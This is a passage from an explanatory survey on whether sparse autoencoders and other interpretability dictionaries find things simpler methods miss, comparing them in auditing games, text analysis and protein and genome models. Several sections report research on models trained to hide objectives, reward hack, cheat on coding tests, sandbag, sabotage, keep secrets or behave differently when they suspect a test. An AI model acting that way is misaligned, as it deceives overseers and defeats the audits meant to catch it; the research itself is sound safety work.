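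Of the three methods, only this one required researchers to start with the idea of a persona, and it can't reveal a trait that nobody has named. Researchers could easily guess "evil" after a model recommends robbing a bank, but few would have thought to build a vector for understatement. Soligo and colleagues' method could have found the direction but not shown what it represents. The dictionary did both, but it required training an SAE on 136 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues say the dictionary helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did, which is plausible but hard to check.

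None of these methods shows that suppressing a persona direction during training reliably reduces misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two experiments with apparently conflicting results. In one, removing a persona direction throughout a low-rank fine-tune, which adjusts relatively few numbers, cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. In the other, steering a model away from the persona throughout a full fine-tune raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Training may compensate for constant steering, which would leave the model closer to the persona once the steering stops.

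### Latents for suspecting a test

Anthropic compared latents across the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article on an AI news site, reports that latents for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. These latents were active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model was much less likely to say it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

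The pattern was visible in the model's output alone. Fortune (2025) reports that the model often recognised tests and told safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. The steering experiment used such remarks as a measure, so the researchers already knew by then that the model made them. It was therefore expected that the model would represent test-like scenarios. The link to rationalism and AI safety was unexpected, although it makes some sense if people in that community write many of the stories in which an AI faces this sort of temptation.

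The dictionary added evidence that these representations affect behaviour, which a model's remarks alone can't show. But a latent for suspicious content might instead make a model cautious about scams and dubious requests in general. Suppressing it could then increase misbehaviour even if the model did not represent the situation as a test.

A dictionary might also detect a model's unstated awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic suspected such awareness in its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but seems to have inferred it from behaviour. In all three extreme scenarios, the model often said it was being tested, according to the system card (the report Anthropic publishes with a model), which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Because the other tests were close variants of these, Anthropic assumed that the model recognised them too, and chose not to report the full results.

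It is unclear how much of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that recognising tests was not the main cause, because the model also improved in situations it could not have distinguished from ordinary use.

### Dictionaries built to compare two models

The SAE for GPT-4o came from the model before fine-tuning, so it might have had no latent for anything that training added. Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024 partly to get around this problem. A crosscoder learns one set of latents for two models and gives each latent a separate direction in each. Leaving out the offsets, it reconstructs the activations as

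$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\mathrm{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\mathrm{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

where f_j is the strength of latent j. If a latent's direction has zero length in the base model, it seems to represent something that only the chat model has.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this inference often fails. The sparsity penalty is proportional to the lengths of both directions, so it can shrink a short one to nothing. Suppose that a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.15 to the base model's, and that the penalty is 0.4 per unit. If s is the true contribution and c the reconstructed one, training minimises

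$$(s-c)^2 + 0.4c$$

The best c is s − 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder then reconstructs 0.8 units in the chat model and none in the base model, so the concept looks exclusive to the chat model.

The other problem is that the penalty is the same whether a concept uses one shared latent or two latents that each have a direction in only one model. Training can therefore split a shared concept into a "chat-only" latent and a "base-only" latent. Minder and colleagues found both problems in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, where most of the 3,176 latents labeled chat-only were not specific to the chat model. They largely fixed this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest latents in each batch, which discourages using two latents for one concept.

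Dictionary size can create false differences too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which the shared and exclusive factors are known. A dictionary with 1,024 latents for 700 factors produced a gap in density between shared and exclusive latents like the one reported for real models. The gap disappeared with 4,096 latents for 450 factors.

The improved crosscoder learned latents for harmful requests, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own feelings. These were mostly expected, because developers train chat models to handle such cases. Many of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

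That observation led Minder and colleagues to feed base-model activations into the later layers of the chat model and measure how far its predictions moved from normal. Adding the most chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-ranked latents brought the predictions closer to normal. Copying the chat model's plain activations at the template tokens alone did as well or slightly better, though the latents are easier to describe in words.

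### Describing a fine-tune without a dictionary

Plain differences in activations can also reveal what a model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and others ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words by inserting them into a prompt, and also used them to steer the fine-tuned model. Training on lists of numbers had led one model to express a love of cats. Its differences translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts were unrelated to cats.

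The researchers then ran a test on 33 fine-tuned models. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, with no hints about the training, and let it send each model five prompts. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. The test compared plain differences only with prompting, so it doesn't show that they work better than a dictionary.

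Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made that comparison on ten fine-tuned models. They report that standard crosscoders consistently fail on narrow fine-tunes, because a small change has little effect on the reconstruction loss. They therefore added a term that rewards reconstructing the difference Δ between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|\Delta - (W_{\mathrm{ft}} - W_{\mathrm{base}})\,\mathbf{z}\right\|_2^2$$

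Here **z** holds the latents' strengths, and the two matrices hold their directions in the fine-tuned and base models. The new crosscoder outperformed other dictionary methods. It only matched plain differences, but it did not need an agent to question the model.

For narrow fine-tunes, then, a dictionary has no clear advantage in identifying the subject of the training. But knowing the subject doesn't explain the training's wider effects. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the plain differences translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments", which don't explain why such training causes misbehaviour on other subjects.

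The strong results for plain differences may not extend to ordinary training either. In the same study, broad chat training left few or no readable traces. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text to the fine-tuning data kept the agent's average grade at or below 2 out of 5.

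## Blind audits and contests with simpler methods

In most of the cases described so far, the people who found a simpler route to a dictionary's finding already knew what the finding was. An auditing game avoids this problem. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. The first group can score the attempt, and different searchers can try different tools on the same model. A planted behaviour can't be an unanticipated finding, because somebody had to think of it first, but the game tests whether a tool can lead people to something they had not thought of themselves.

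### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have one hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits. The motivation was a form of reward hacking, or getting high scores in training in ways the designers did not intend. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, mentions putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. The researchers also trained the model to conceal its motivation, so an auditor could notice many of the habits and still miss what connected them.

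*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Marks later listed this auditing game among the tasks on which SAE-based techniques had at first seemed the best available, until semantic search, a simpler method, also did well. Semantic search looks for passages in the training data that are close in meaning to a query, typically by comparing embeddings.

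A search of the training data for "chocolate in recipes" could find a passage about adding cocoa to soup. Auditors can choose such searches based on the target model's odd habits, without using its activations or having any idea of the hidden objective. But they need access to the training data, which outside auditors often lack, and the data must contain evidence of the objective.

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in 2025, therefore replaced them with language-model agents. The paper describes both interpretability tools and semantic search as key to winning. So the dictionary helped searchers who didn't know the answer, but semantic search helped them too.

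A newer method may also replace the dictionary when the training data is unavailable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation vector **h** in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description z. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2$$

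where AR is the model that rebuilds the vector. The aim is the same as an SAE's, except that a passage of text takes the place of the list of latents. Agents with this tool identified the cause of the model's odd habits more often than baseline agents did, and could do so without its training data, which earlier agents had not managed. The descriptions sometimes include false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. This was Anthropic's test of its own method on its own model, and outside groups would need to repeat it on other models.

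### A full stop at the end of the text

Dictionaries have also exposed spurious correlations, which are cues that predict a dataset's labels but have no real connection to what the labels mean. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found one while comparing SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 tasks. The task was to tell text written by ChatGPT from text written by people, using Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token. A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then checked the data and found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space.

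They then reached the same conclusion with a logistic-regression probe. They trained it to separate ChatGPT's texts from human ones, ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at the highest-scoring tokens, much as researchers do when they label latents. Those tokens were punctuation. They knew the answer by then, but no step in the procedure depended on knowing it. Counting final characters would have been even simpler. The result also shows that a probe can find a concept other than the one in its labels, since these labels recorded who wrote each text, not its punctuation.

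In a second case, the dictionary kept some advantage. CoLA is a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with a "grammatical" label did look wrong. Logistic regression picked out such sentences too. Kantamneni and colleagues then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On the sentences voted mislabelled, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because logistic regression had learned to reproduce the bad labels, while the dictionary was trained without labels. The vote is an imperfect standard, since human speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

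The researchers also note that a probe gives one direction, which will mostly reflect the strongest cue. If a dataset has several spurious cues, a dictionary could list them separately. That would be an advantage for discovery, but neither of these cases required it.

### SHIFT and the gendered words

In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method for removing a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue. Researchers find the latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy. A person then reads the texts that activate each latent and decides whether that latent is relevant to the task. The researchers switch off the irrelevant latents and can then train the classifier a little further.

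One test of SHIFT used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. In the training data, gender perfectly predicted whether the person was a nurse or a professor, but in the test data gender and profession were unrelated. A classifier built on a small language model, Pythia 70M, was 63% accurate on the test data. With SHIFT and further training it reached 93%, as high as a classifier trained on data without the correlation.

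*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that much simpler methods do almost as well as SHIFT or better. Ten of the 55 latents that SHIFT switched off were in a dictionary for the token embeddings, the vectors the model starts with before processing any context. These latents can respond only to individual tokens, such as "she". The post also describes a method that uses no dictionary and instead deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training the classifier.

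| Correction | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | – |
| Switch off all 55 latents | 88.5% | 76% |
| Switch off only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Switch off only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Switch off all 55, then train further | 93% | – |
| Delete gendered words, classifier at layer 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Delete gendered words, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

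The SHIFT classifier also used layer 4, where deletion did slightly worse than switching off all 55 latents. Deletion matched the full method only at layer 1. Even so, someone who wanted an unbiased classifier for this task would not have needed a dictionary.

The comparison is less informative about discovery. A person can delete gendered words only after realising that gender is the problem, while someone using SHIFT might notice an unsuspected cue when reading the latents. But researchers chose this dataset because of its gender bias, so the experiment didn't test this. SHIFT may also have worked only because switching off the latents had roughly the same effect as deleting the words, in which case it might fail on cues that don't correspond to particular words.

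### Two readings of a strong baseline

Marks, who worked on both the auditing game and SHIFT, draws two lessons from cases in which a simple method does as well as SAEs. One is that the task was less impressive than it had seemed, so success on it is weaker evidence that SAEs in particular are useful. The other is that fewer tasks than expected require interpretability at all. The weight each lesson deserves depends on the simple method.

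He thinks semantic search mostly supports the second lesson. It doesn't use the model's internals, and its success showed that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than his team had realised. The punctuation probe is different because it reads activations and the researchers interpreted its direction, so he says most of the credit moves from SAEs to another interpretability method. If they had used the probe only as a classifier, he would count it as a non-interpretability method.

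Marks concludes that Bias in Bios was an easier task than he had expected, and he is now less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. He still thinks the underlying idea is sound. He thinks the impressive part was removing a known cue without labelled data to isolate it, and he is unsure whether interpretability helps to discover such cues. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated.

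These distinctions matter more for deciding what to research next than for judging an individual discovery, because under either reading somebody could have made the discovery without a dictionary. Results on an easy task also don't show how a dictionary would do on a hard one. Another commenter in the same discussion suggests that black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, often give good enough explanations today but may not in the future.

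### Secrets that models refuse to tell

Later contests used many more models and replaced the human auditors with language models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a secret while refusing to reveal it. One family gave hints about a secret word such as "gold". Another followed extra instructions written in base64. The third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it.

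A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret, with help from one tool at a time. Two of the tools are black-box methods. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the target's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the target continue. In user persona sampling, the target writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply.

For the SAE tool, the researchers ranked latents by a score that favours strong activity but penalises latents that are active on most text:

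$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here ā_f is the latent's average strength on the chosen tokens, and d_f is the share of tokens in a large body of text that activate it. A latent with an average strength of 2 that is active on half of all tokens scores 2 ln 2, or about 1.4. A latent with an average strength of 0.5 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores about 4.6. The auditor received either descriptions of the highest-scoring latents or the tokens most similar to those latents' directions.

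When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user persona sampling both succeeded more than 90% of the time for the base64 instructions and the user's gender. In these two settings, the SAE tool also improved on reading the answer alone, but by less than the other two methods did. No method worked well for the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed its English token. Prefilling worked better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

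Cywiński and colleagues explain the SAE's weaker results by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. No dictionary can reveal a secret that isn't represented in the activations on that prompt, so the choice of prompt matters even for a tool that reads activations.

The auditors also knew what sort of secret to look for, and for gender they had only two options. They mainly needed the tool to supply the missing word or instruction, which is much easier than noticing that there is something unusual to look for.

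### Fifty-six models and a choice of tools

AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, gives auditors less help. It covers 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and growing defensiveness about the dignity of inanimate objects. The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced four models per behaviour and 56 in all.

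The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. Each tool was tested in 16 runs on each model, so its overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

The most successful tools were "scaffolded", meaning that a second language model wrote varied prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results to the agent. Text completion, in the table below, gives the target plain text to continue, without chat formatting.

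| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated questioner | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. As a group, the five tools that use activations did best on models trained on documents with the weaker of the two methods for preventing confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone. The group's average includes honesty steering, which often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

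The best result for SAEs came from a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, where latents for AI governance and for criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time in a single comparison, but the researchers picked this example from many. Other tools did better on the same model. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 runs, and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) in 14.

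Sometimes the SAE provided the right clue, but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers to the test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert might have done better. Agents made similar mistakes with black-box evidence, for example by misreading a report of a model's growing enthusiasm as a sign of flattery.

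The benchmark compares complete tools, which also differ in ways that have little to do with activations. Prefilling without scaffolding was no better than chat, so most of the gain came from the second model's varied prompts. The SAE tool used 50 generic prompts, which may not have covered Russia or test cases. The second model's work also didn't count towards the agent's 25,000-token limit. A fairer comparison would let the second model choose the SAE's prompts too. For now, we can conclude that this SAE tool was less useful to this agent than automated prompting, but not that dictionaries generally contain less information about hidden behaviours.

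*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared an SAE method with plain language models at describing how two models' answers differ, giving both methods the same text. The SAE came from a third model that read the answers. For each latent, the researchers compared how often it was active on the two sets of answers, and a language model turned the largest differences into 40 hypotheses. Language models without an SAE were competitive with this method. Dictionaries therefore have no clear lead even in generating hypotheses, the use their supporters most often recommend.

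### Planted and natural behaviours

The way researchers plant a behaviour can favour some tools over others. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on data related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret on all kinds of text and made tools that read activations look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

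Black-box tools can benefit in a similar way. On AuditBench's document-trained models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs, depending on the method used to prevent confession. It helped much less on models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may write another one when asked to continue plain text. If a behaviour developed naturally over long and varied training, there might be no such documents to imitate. The behaviour might also be more spread out in the activations, so both kinds of tool could do worse.

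People also tend to plant behaviours that other people can guess. AI researchers already worry about flattery, secret loyalties and invented citations, so an agent can test for these without any clue from the model. An agent that lists 100 behaviours it considers equally plausible and guesses ten of them will succeed 10% of the time without any evidence if the planted behaviour is on its list, and never if it isn't. A dictionary might be most valuable for finding behaviours that are not on anyone's list, but a benchmark written from such a list can't measure this well.

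A failed audit can reflect a weak planted behaviour as well as a weak tool, and some planted behaviours may hardly appear. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, using Qwen3 14B as a control. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. The lower end of the 95% interval for its lead over the control also had to be above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. However, AuditBench's main results are for models based on Llama 3.3 70B, all of which showed their behaviour more than the original model did.

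AuditBench also has no benign models, so its success rates don't show how often a tool would lead to a false accusation. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared both benign ones. Random guessing would label all five correctly one time in 32. But the test was fairly easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

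According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues found in a 2025 auditing game that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Such a model can give a wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake, so questioning it may reveal little.

Researchers can also test models whose developers trained them to hide information for reasons unrelated to the research. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies prefilling, honesty prompts and other methods to models that withhold information on sensitive topics. This avoids artefacts from planting a secret, although researchers still need to know the censored facts to score the answers.

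## Discoveries about texts, proteins and genomes

Researchers in other fields use dictionaries to study questions that, unlike those in auditing games, have no known answer, such as why people click on one headline over another or what a stretch of DNA does. They can check the hypotheses they draw from a dictionary against clicks, databases or experiments, without relying on the network itself.

These studies can produce discoveries about the data without explaining how the network computes. If a latent leads researchers to notice that readers avoid headlines about the environment, they have learned something about readers, and the claim could be true even if the latent described the network badly. A result reveals a mechanism in the network only when it shows how the network itself works, for example how it represents something biologists have known for decades.

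### From texts to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for finding which concepts in texts predict an outcome. An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers train an SAE with about a thousand latents on these embeddings. The dictionary can be small because it only has to cover one kind of text.

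They then choose latents with a lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients:

$$\min_{\boldsymbol\beta}\; \frac{1}{N}\|\mathbf{y} - Z\boldsymbol\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\boldsymbol\beta\|_1$$

Here **y** holds the outcomes for N texts, Z holds every latent's strength on every text, and **β** holds one coefficient per latent. The penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and the researchers adjust λ until the number they want, usually 20, are nonzero.

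GPT-4o labels a latent by comparing ten texts that activate the latent strongly with ten that activate it weakly, then proposing a concept that separates them. The researchers generate three labels this way and keep the one that best predicts the latent's activity on 200 examples. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then marks which held-out texts contain each concept, and a regression tests whether these marks predict the outcome. With 20 hypotheses, each must have a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

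The last step doesn't use the latents, so it can catch an unreliable latent before anyone relies on it, as Peng and colleagues point out.

Movva and colleagues also prove that a good label for a predictive latent must itself be predictive. For an outcome Y between 0 and 1, they define a concept's separation score as

$$S(\hat Z) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \hat Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y\mid \hat Z=0]\,\right|$$

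where Ẑ is 1 if the text contains the concept. If Z is 1 when the latent is active, then

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{recall},\,\text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\,\Pr[Z=0])}$$

Here precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept. Suppose that 5% of texts contain the concept, 5% activate the latent, and the latent's score is 0.30. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the label's score differs from the latent's by at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so it is at least 0.195. If both are 0.6, the limit is about 0.42, which is more than 0.30, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the label's score is above zero.

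### Headlines and speeches

The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. The task was to predict which of two headlines got more clicks. The task for speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007 was to predict the speaker's party, and the task for restaurant reviews was to predict the rating.

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic is a topic model that groups similar texts. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model examples and asks it for hypotheses directly. The table shows how many hypotheses, out of 20, were significant on held-out texts.

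| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

The counts favour methods whose hypotheses don't overlap. HypotheSAEs had a smaller lead in overall prediction, with an AUROC of 0.70 on speeches against 0.68 for HypoGeniC. The comparison with direct prompting was also somewhat uneven, because HypoGeniC proposed hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, its default, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o for its labels. On speeches, HypoGeniC and NLParam also learned from only 20,000 of the 114,000 training examples, because using them all would have cost too much.

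The researchers also tested whether each method could recover known topics, using Wikipedia articles marked as positive if they were on any of five topics. HypotheSAEs identified hurricanes and episodes of *The Simpsons* exactly. Its other three hypotheses were related to the correct topics but too broad or too narrow, such as New York roads instead of roads across the northeastern United States. It still did better than the other methods.

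### Were the hypotheses new?

To judge novelty, Movva and colleagues tested whether their hypotheses added anything to earlier lists. Gentzkow and colleagues had published 300 phrases that distinguish the parties' speeches. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding the 33 significant hypotheses from a run of 100 raised this to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant after controlling for the phrases. For headlines, Batista and Ross had used a language model to produce five hypotheses, which gave an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

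This shows that the hypotheses contain information missing from those lists, but it doesn't show that nobody had suspected them. Political scientists could have suspected without a dictionary that Democrats in those years criticised tax breaks for the wealthy and the handling of the Iraq war. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", probably because Republicans held the majority and managed more of the daily business. BERTopic found similar procedural topics.

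Other researchers had found that negative words in headlines attract clicks and positive words reduce them. HypotheSAEs produced more specific results, linking more clicks to embarrassing situations and offensive behaviour, and fewer to projects that help a community. These are at most unexpected details.

Other methods independently found some of the same results. NLParam and HypoGeniC both found that questions in headlines reduce clicks, and NLParam found that surprise increases them. But none of the other methods produced a significant hypothesis about environmental issues or community projects, both of which were associated with fewer clicks. The dictionary seems to have produced a broader list, which is useful when researchers don't know which hypothesis will matter.

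### Later work on texts

Researchers have since changed how they select and test hypotheses. Because the SAE is trained before latents are selected, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) can add conditions such as policy area to the selection step. This helps when a concept marks Republicans in speeches on one subject and Democrats in speeches on another, because the two effects could cancel out in an overall comparison. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE trained on a separate body of text, then applies formal statistical tests to the data of interest. The candidate concepts therefore can't have been fitted to the data used to test them.

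Peng and colleagues describe two uses of sparse dictionaries to study language models' outputs. Tjuatja and Neubig found that a larger OLMo 2 model was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Movva and others studied the human judgments that developers use to train chatbots, and found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A standard toxicity classifier could have revealed the first preference, but few people would have thought to test for the second.

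A dictionary may not be the best way to find such patterns. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* argues that analysis by language models alone is hard to scale, and that a dictionary supplies many hypotheses. But in the 2026 comparison discussed earlier, language models were competitive with an SAE at describing differences between two models' answers.

### Missing labels in protein databases

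Databases record much of what biologists know about proteins and genomes, so many suggestions are easy to check. But a match shows that somebody already knew the answer. A suggestion with no match could be a discovery or a mistake, and finding out which takes further work.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that learns to predict a protein's hidden amino acids from the rest of its sequence. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. When they shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no latent matched any of the concepts, although hundreds still tracked single amino acids. The matches therefore depend on what the model learned.

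To count as a match, a latent needed an F1 score above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. This score combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Simon and Zou changed their recall measure to count a whole region as found when a latent detects any part of it, because many latents are narrower than the database's concepts. For example, one latent is active on just two positions in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Under the original measure, it has perfect precision but a recall of 0.011, for an F1 of about 0.02. Under the new one, its recall and F1 both rise to 1. The new measure is a sensible way to assess whether a latent identifies a region, but it gives little information about whether the latent shows where the region begins and ends.

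Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in Swiss-Prot. One latent was strongly active on a protein with no label for a Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. Every other protein that strongly activated the latent had the label, and InterPro, another database, listed a Nudix motif for this one. InterPro also confirmed that Swiss-Prot was missing a label for a region found in protein-cutting enzymes. These checks support the latents, but InterPro had already recorded both facts. The checks also confirm only that the pattern occurs somewhere in the protein, not that the latent marks its exact position.

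A third latent led the researchers to propose binding sites in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. They inferred the sites from labels on a similar protein and say the sites still need validation. The proposal could add to what biologists know, but it has the weakest support of the three.

Many protein patterns could still be unknown. Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for fewer than 20% of the latents across layers, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short protein motifs has only about 350 entries. But a latent without a database label may still represent something known. Simon and Zou show one that tracks a known type of helix that Swiss-Prot doesn't label.

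Automatic descriptions of latents can't establish that a dictionary has found something new either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions predicted latents' activity well, with a median correlation of 0.72, but an accurate description can be of something biologists already know. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a larger dictionary, and GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 of its latents. Since every latent received a biological description, having one doesn't by itself show that a latent represents real biology.

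### Viral DNA in Evo 2

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a DNA model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Evo 2's developers and the interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on one layer of the 7-billion-parameter version. They mostly searched for latents that matched known types of sequence. They found some for genes, for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches, and for parts of protein structure, and most of these results were expected.

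The most interesting latent activates on prophages, which are viruses' DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. It also activates on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of DNA that bacteria copy from viruses and keep as a record of past infections. Biologists already knew where spacers come from, so the link is not a discovery about bacteria. But the latent unexpectedly stayed active when the researchers scrambled the spacers, so Evo 2 seems to associate a spacer's place in the CRISPR array with viruses, without needing to recognise the viral sequence.

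The latent also responded to regions that a standard virus-finding program had missed. Some contained genes typical of prophages, which makes them reasonable candidates, but the researchers did not confirm them in the laboratory. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, later tested the same latent on many genomes. The latent worked cleanly in some but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing, was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier built on Evo 2. The latent did fairly well though nobody had trained it to detect prophages, but its unexplained activity doesn't necessarily mark unknown viruses.

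Other work on DNA models is similarly cautious. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) scored latents against known sites where proteins bind to DNA, so the test couldn't identify a new kind of site. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library, describes its SAE tool as an initial step, not a fully validated method for biological discovery. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) treats its SAE results as candidate associations because the researchers selected and displayed the latents using the same data.

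### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The boldest claim of a biological discovery concerns a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, Prima Mente's model of human DNA. A classifier built on Pleiades detects the disease from loose DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire expected it to rely mainly on methylation, chemical marks on DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's.

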